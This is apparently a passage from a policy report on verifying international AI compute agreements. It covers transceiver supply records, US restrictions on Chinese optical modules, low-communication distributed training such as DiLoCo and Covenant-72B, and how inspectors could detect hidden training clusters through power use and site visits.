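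The tally also doesn't show where accelerators are. If OpenAI rents them from Microsoft, Epoch AI counts them as Microsoft's, regardless of location. The tally is therefore more reassuring about who the biggest owners are than about where they keep their chips. Five American cloud and internet companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). An agreement could require these companies to declare every building. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

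Estimates of China's computing power vary widely depending on what they include. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, including smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category of its chip tally, which had inflated the category by around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world total (*Changelog*, 2026). Public equipment data probably couldn't have revealed the error, because a million H100s would need 2 to 3 million modules, and analysts' figures for 2025 differ by about that much. With manufacturers' unit counts, an analyst might have noticed that the modules for those accelerators didn't exist.

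Nvidia reports its networking revenue separately from its computing revenue, which makes up 80–85% of its data-center sales. Epoch AI mostly ignores the networking revenue when it counts chips, according to its *Methodology*. The ratio of networking to computing revenue would be a rough check at best, because a company that buys Nvidia accelerators may buy its switches from Arista or Cisco. A fall in the ratio could mean only that more customers had done so.

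Equipment data would be more useful for identifying the owners of the 3.36 million accelerators in the "Other" category. At two to three modules per accelerator, they would need between 6.7 million and 10 million modules. If suppliers named the buyers, an analyst could check whether a small cloud company that bought 20,000 modules also appeared in the accelerator records. If it didn't, inspectors would know to question that company.

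Suppliers treat their customer lists as confidential, though, and the lists may not name the final buyer. Innolight sells modules to Nvidia, for example, and when Nvidia resells them as part of a larger order, only Nvidia knows the final buyer. The same is true of a reseller that sells modules under its own label. An analyst who added Innolight's sales to Nvidia's could also count the same modules twice.

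Serial numbers could solve much of this. A transceiver normally stores its maker's name, a part number and a serial number in a small memory that the switch can read. If an agreement required manufacturers to hand over lists of serial numbers, owners of declared sites could report the numbers their switches read, and inspectors could spot-check the reports. Inspectors would then match individual modules to the manufacturers' lists instead of subtracting one estimate from another. Relabelled modules would need a record linking the old number to the new one, and the method would depend on manufacturers handing over complete lists. No current proposal for verifying AI agreements appears to include this method.

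### American restrictions on Chinese modules

US restrictions may split the market that these figures describe. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, acted against equipment containing "logic-bearing hardware components" from companies on its security blacklist, the Covered List. It named optical transceivers as an example, according to Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be 'terrible,' analysts say*. In early August Reuters reported that officials were drafting a separate ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models. Innolight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

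Officials worry that China could use the transceiver modules to steal data or disrupt American data centers. Cignal AI rejects this concern, pointing out that a transceiver only converts signals and has no outside management connection of its own.

Kwon's *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (2026) reports that the FCC's final rule on equipment approvals, settled by mid-September, left out transceivers. On 25 September, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems, according to AsiaOne's *US lawmakers aim to keep China's datacenter tech out* (2026). The import ban was still a draft on 11 November. Microsoft and other companies were lobbying against it, and the FCC hadn't commented publicly. Two of Reuters' sources said officials were considering banning only 3.2-terabit-per-second modules, according to AsiaOne.

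A ban could improve the records outside China. TrendForce expects that Chinese makers who want to keep American customers would need traceable origins for their components and separate supply chains, which is close to what an inspector would ask for. Production would also continue to move abroad. Innolight and other Chinese makers are already adding capacity in Thailand and Indonesia, and American firms are outsourcing more work there, according to TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026). More modules would cross more borders, which would create more customs declarations, but analysts would have to avoid counting half-finished modules twice.

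The definition of "Chinese" would also affect the data. Cignal AI asks whether the term would cover a module that Innolight sells under its TeraHop brand and assembles in Malaysia with an American signal processor and American optics. If the ban depended on where a module was made, suppliers would have a reason to change the stated origin. If it depended on who owned the maker, they might sell through joint ventures or under other companies' labels. Either response would make it harder to compare sales figures from before and after the ban.

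Inside China, the records would probably become less useful. Exporters that lost American orders would look for customers at home, where TrendForce already expects excess capacity and falling prices. Fast modules would become more common in ordinary Chinese data centers, so a large domestic order would be less surprising. Chinese makers would also have more reason to replace American signal processors and Japanese lasers, and foreign suppliers would no longer see those sales.

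If the threshold were 3.2 terabits per second, most of these changes would be years away. Morgan Stanley expects production of 3.2T modules to increase only from 2028 and widespread installation to follow in 2029, according to AsiaOne. Until then, American companies could keep buying Chinese 800G and 1.6T modules, and Chinese exporters would keep most of the foreign customers whose purchase records inspectors might see.

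## Whether large-scale training still needs a dense network

Suppliers' records can expose a hidden cluster only if its owner has to buy networking equipment. Training has needed fast links between accelerators so far, but researchers have spent several years reducing how much accelerators have to communicate. They have done this mostly to combine chips in distant data centers and to keep a run going when some chips fail.

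### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. In ordinary training, all copies of the model add up their gradients after every step. In DiLoCo, separate groups of accelerators start with the same weights, and each group takes H steps on its own share of the data without communicating with the others. The groups then average their weight changes, use the average to update the shared weights, and start the next round from the updated weights.

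Suppose two groups start with one of the model's weights at 1.00. After 100 steps, the first group has moved it to 0.90 and the second to 0.80. The average change is 0.15, so plain averaging would give a new shared weight of 0.85. Douillard and colleagues got a much better model by treating the average change as a gradient and giving it to a second optimizer. This optimizer has momentum, so if earlier rounds moved the weight in the same direction, it moves the weight further than plain averaging would.

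A higher H means less communication but gives the groups more time to drift apart, which can make the model worse.

### The traffic between groups

As in ordinary training, groups that combine their results in a ring each send nearly twice the data they are adding up. A group counts as one participant here, because it can first combine its own accelerators' results internally. For a model with P parameters of b bytes each, a group therefore sends about 2Pb bytes per round. If a step takes t seconds, a round lasts Ht seconds, and

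average traffic per group ≈ 2Pb/(Ht).

If a model has 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each and a step takes 10 seconds, then with H = 1 each group sends 400 GB every 10 seconds, or 320 gigabits per second. With H = 100, it sends the same 400 GB every 1,000 seconds, or 3.2 gigabits per second.

The formula doesn't include the number of accelerators in the group. A group of 10,000 accelerators with 400-gigabit links can send 4 million gigabits per second internally, over 12,000 times as much as it has to send to other groups even with H = 1. A few large groups can therefore train together over relatively few long-distance links, even without DiLoCo. Developers already do this. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as models trained across multiple clusters. Nvidia trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 across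 data centers, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of decentralized computing.

The formula gives an average rate, but the original DiLoCo sends everything at the end of the round. Over a link of 3.2 gigabits per second, sending 400 GB takes 1,000 seconds, the same time as the 100 training steps take, so the accelerators would be idle half the time. Cutting the wait to 50 seconds would take 64 gigabits per second. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, avoids this idle time by splitting the model into fragments and sending them at different times while training continues, which brings the peak rate much closer to the average.

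### Google's test across four regions

Streaming DiLoCo still made every group wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Each group exchanges fragments of the model with a central program that runs on ordinary processors. They exchange one of the 24 fragments at every step, so each fragment is up to 24 steps old when its turn comes. If a group is late or has failed, the program continues without it.

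Most of the bandwidth results come from a simulation. For a model with 5 billion parameters, one-second steps and eight data centers, ordinary training needs 198 gigabits per second to keep the accelerators computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3, a 60-fold reduction, or 0.84 if the groups also compress their changes from 16 bits per number to 4. In a test on a smaller model, compressing to 4 bits raised the model's error by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32%.

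Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups spread over four regions of the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second and that training was more than 20 times faster than with ordinary synchronization. The comparison favors the new method, because a company planning to use ordinary synchronization would reserve extra bandwidth, and nobody did so for this test. Douillard and colleagues themselves call the comparison "somewhat contrived".

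The researchers found little loss of quality in the models they compared, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters. With eight groups and a 9-billion-parameter model, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for ordinary training. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model did slightly worse, though they expect larger models and longer training to reduce the difference. For the 12-billion-parameter run, they compared speed but not quality.

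### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run over the public internet, in which volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and a blockchain-based system scored contributions and paid for the useful ones. Up to 20 groups contributed in each round, typically with eight Nvidia B200 accelerators each.

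In each round of 30 steps, the groups computed for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. To save bandwidth, each group sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and rounded them to 2 bits. It kept a record of what it had left out and added most of that to the next round, which may be why rounding to 2 bits worked here but failed in Google's test.

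Lidin and colleagues say that no group's connection exceeded 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those limits don't fit the 70 seconds. One group's update is about 2 GB, including the positions of the chosen changes, and each group has to download up to 19 such updates. At 500 megabits per second, 38 GB takes about 10 minutes. Perhaps they meant that the limit applied to each of the eight accelerators separately, in which case the download would take 76 seconds. Either way, the traffic averaged over the whole round is modest, at about 240 megabits per second in and 13 out.

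That average would grow with the number of groups, because each group downloads every other group's update instead of passing sums around a ring. With 200 groups, each would download about ten times as much as with 20. Even with 20, the downloads far exceed the limit of 1 megabit per second in Scher and Thiergart's example of a capped pod.

The model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster and released in 2023. The table gives scores on three of the seven benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. K2 was also trained in an ordinary cluster, and INTELLECT-1 and Consilience are earlier models trained over the internet.

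| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
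| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

These scores can't show how much the slow links reduced quality. The models learned from different data, and Covenant-72B benefited from training sets that didn't exist when Meta trained Llama 2. Measuring that reduction would require training the same model on the same data in an ordinary cluster, which Lidin and colleagues did only at a small scale. The run does show that a model of this size can learn normally over links thousands of times slower than a cluster's.

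### How far behind the frontier

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) names Covenant-72B as the largest model trained on decentralized infrastructure. As of December, its training run still appears to be the largest published low-communication run, though a company or government could have done a larger one without publishing it.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The table compares this with other runs and with the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

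| | Operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest quality test of Decoupled DiLoCo (5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens) | 3 × 10²² | 0.06 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Limit on training runs in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 45 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1,000 |

The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued, the largest runs of late 2026 used nearly 10,000 times as much computing power as Covenant-72B.

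In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, written before Covenant-72B, Epoch AI put the gap at about 1,000-fold and warned that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on internet training staying far behind. A gap of this size is reassuring for an agreement that restricts only frontier models, but much less so for the draft treaty, whose limit is only twice what a group of volunteers has already done in public.

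The gap reflects money and hardware as well as technique. Covenant-72B ran on about 160 accelerators at a time, whereas GPT-4 took an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 older ones. Nobody has published a low-communication run with tens of thousands of accelerators, so it is unclear how well the method would work at that scale. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the method compared better with ordinary training as models grew, which suggests model size is not the problem. The number of groups may matter more, and published runs have used only about 20.

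### Smaller dense networks

In all these runs, each group still had a fast internal network. Douillard, Rush and colleagues describe a group as a scaled-down version of an ordinary training job. If a cluster has room for 80 copies of the model and its owner divides it into eight groups, each group trains ten copies, which exchange gradients at every step as usual. Tensor and expert parallelism also continue within each group. DiLoCo splits the dense network into smaller ones and mostly eliminates the large switched layer that would have joined them.

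How much equipment this saves depends on the size of the groups. The table applies the earlier formulas to 100,000 accelerators with 128-port switches, assuming each group has its own non-blocking network. In the last row, each group has only leaf switches, like the inference groups described earlier.

| Groups | Accelerators per group | Switch layers | Switches | Double-port optical modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
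| 1 | 100,000 | 3 | About 3,900 | 300,000 |
| 8 | 12,500 | 3 | About 3,900 | 300,000 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 2 | About 2,300 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | About 800 | 100,000 |

Dividing a cluster of this size into eight groups, as in Google's test, saves nothing by this calculation, because a group of 12,500 is still too big for two layers of these switches. In practice, an owner might save something by thinning the upper layers. With 20 groups, the number in Covenant-72B, the cluster needs a third fewer modules. The larger saving, which would shrink the equipment record most, requires 100 groups. That is five times as many as in any published run, so the evidence that training would work is weakest at that number.

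Small groups can leave no sales record of scale-out networking equipment. A typical group in Covenant-72B was a single server whose eight accelerators communicated over its built-in scale-up network. The owner needed an internet connection but no scale-out switches or optical transceivers. Inspectors with perfect sales records for those switches and transceivers would have missed the group, though they could still have found the server or its accelerators.

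Between these extremes, network records keep much of their value. A group of 5,000 accelerators needs about 117 fast switches, which would still be hard to explain as equipment for a bitcoin mine or smelter. The modules for 20 such groups would show up as a surplus in a national supply balance even if each group had ordered from a different supplier.

The links between groups provide little additional evidence. An ordinary business internet connection can carry 3.2 gigabits per second, but groups that exchange gradients at every step need hundreds of gigabits per second over long distances. Those groups have to lease fibre and buy coherent transceivers, though only a handful of transceivers for each site.

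### Honest companies may change their networks too

Developers have a good reason to adopt these methods at declared sites, because one failed accelerator can stop all the others in ordinary training. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, cites Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, or about one every three hours. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million accelerators that each failed once a year on average. Ordinary training made useful progress 58% of the time, even when the system could drop failed accelerators and continue without them. With eight separate groups, the figure rose to 88%.

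If large companies start building clusters this way, they may buy fewer upper-layer switches, and the number of modules per accelerator will fall at declared sites as well as hidden ones. Inspectors who kept using an old ratio would underestimate how many accelerators a surplus of modules could connect. They could correct this by recounting at declared sites, if they had access to enough of them.

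Google's system can also combine different generations of chips in one run. Douillard reports that mixing TPU v6e and v5p chips, which run at different speeds, did not reduce the model's quality. A count of only the newest accelerators would therefore miss older chips that could contribute to a hidden run.

As more of a developer's computing goes to generating synthetic data and to reinforcement learning, a smaller share of its accelerators needs a dense network between groups. This change has little to do with DiLoCo. Both kinds of work consist largely of inference, which separate groups of accelerators can do without exchanging gradients, though they need a new copy of the weights from time to time. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI considers spreading a 10-gigawatt training run over many large sites. It tests the hardest case, in which all the computing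 power goes to ordinary training on text, but expects that much of it would really go to synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### More sites leave more traces

Splitting a cluster across many sites makes training less efficient and gives the owner more sites to hide. Rahman (2026) simulated low-communication training runs in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that they could exceed existing and proposed training limits at extra cost. Chip tracking was among the strongest remedies. Part of the extra cost is for more accelerators, so a split cluster adds more entries to any chip register than a single cluster doing the same work.

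Groups of chips too small to need much of a network can be detected mainly by their electricity use. Parshall calculates that a group of 16 H100s would draw 26 kilowatts. That would be hard to hide in a home, where the cooling would probably take a second air conditioner running all year. Sacramento's electricity utility has flagged customers to the police for averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of that.

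About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, but a group on its own meter would still stand out among them by its steady load. A group behind a larger customer's meter is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that a host would need at least five times the group's own load to cover it, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites qualify. Power data can't single out the right ones, so inspectors have to visit. Suppose 131 groups are hidden among these sites and inspectors choose 2,650 sites a year at random. After two years they have visited 2.25% of them, and the chance that they have missed every group is

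(1 − 0.0225)¹³¹ ≈ 5%.

They would therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With ten times as many groups, about 270 visits a year would be enough, but with 13 groups it would take about 24,000. Far fewer sites could conceal a larger group. A group of 2,048 accelerators draws 3.3 megawatts, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites could supply that much power.

These figures assume that every visit to the right site finds the group. If a small group can hide in a much larger host, Parshall's hardest case rises to about 40,000 inspections a year, more than the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out. The method also relies on trustworthy grid data, which inspectors might have for a private company in their own country but not for a rival government.

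Finding one group could lead investigators to the rest, because its accelerators have to exchange updates with the other groups and its owner had to buy the accelerators from someone. Workers could also reveal the groups. Parshall estimates that a 16-accelerator group needs a technician's visit about once a year, so 130 groups would keep one or two people busy full time. Electricians, internet providers and the host's own staff might notice an unusual installation and report it.
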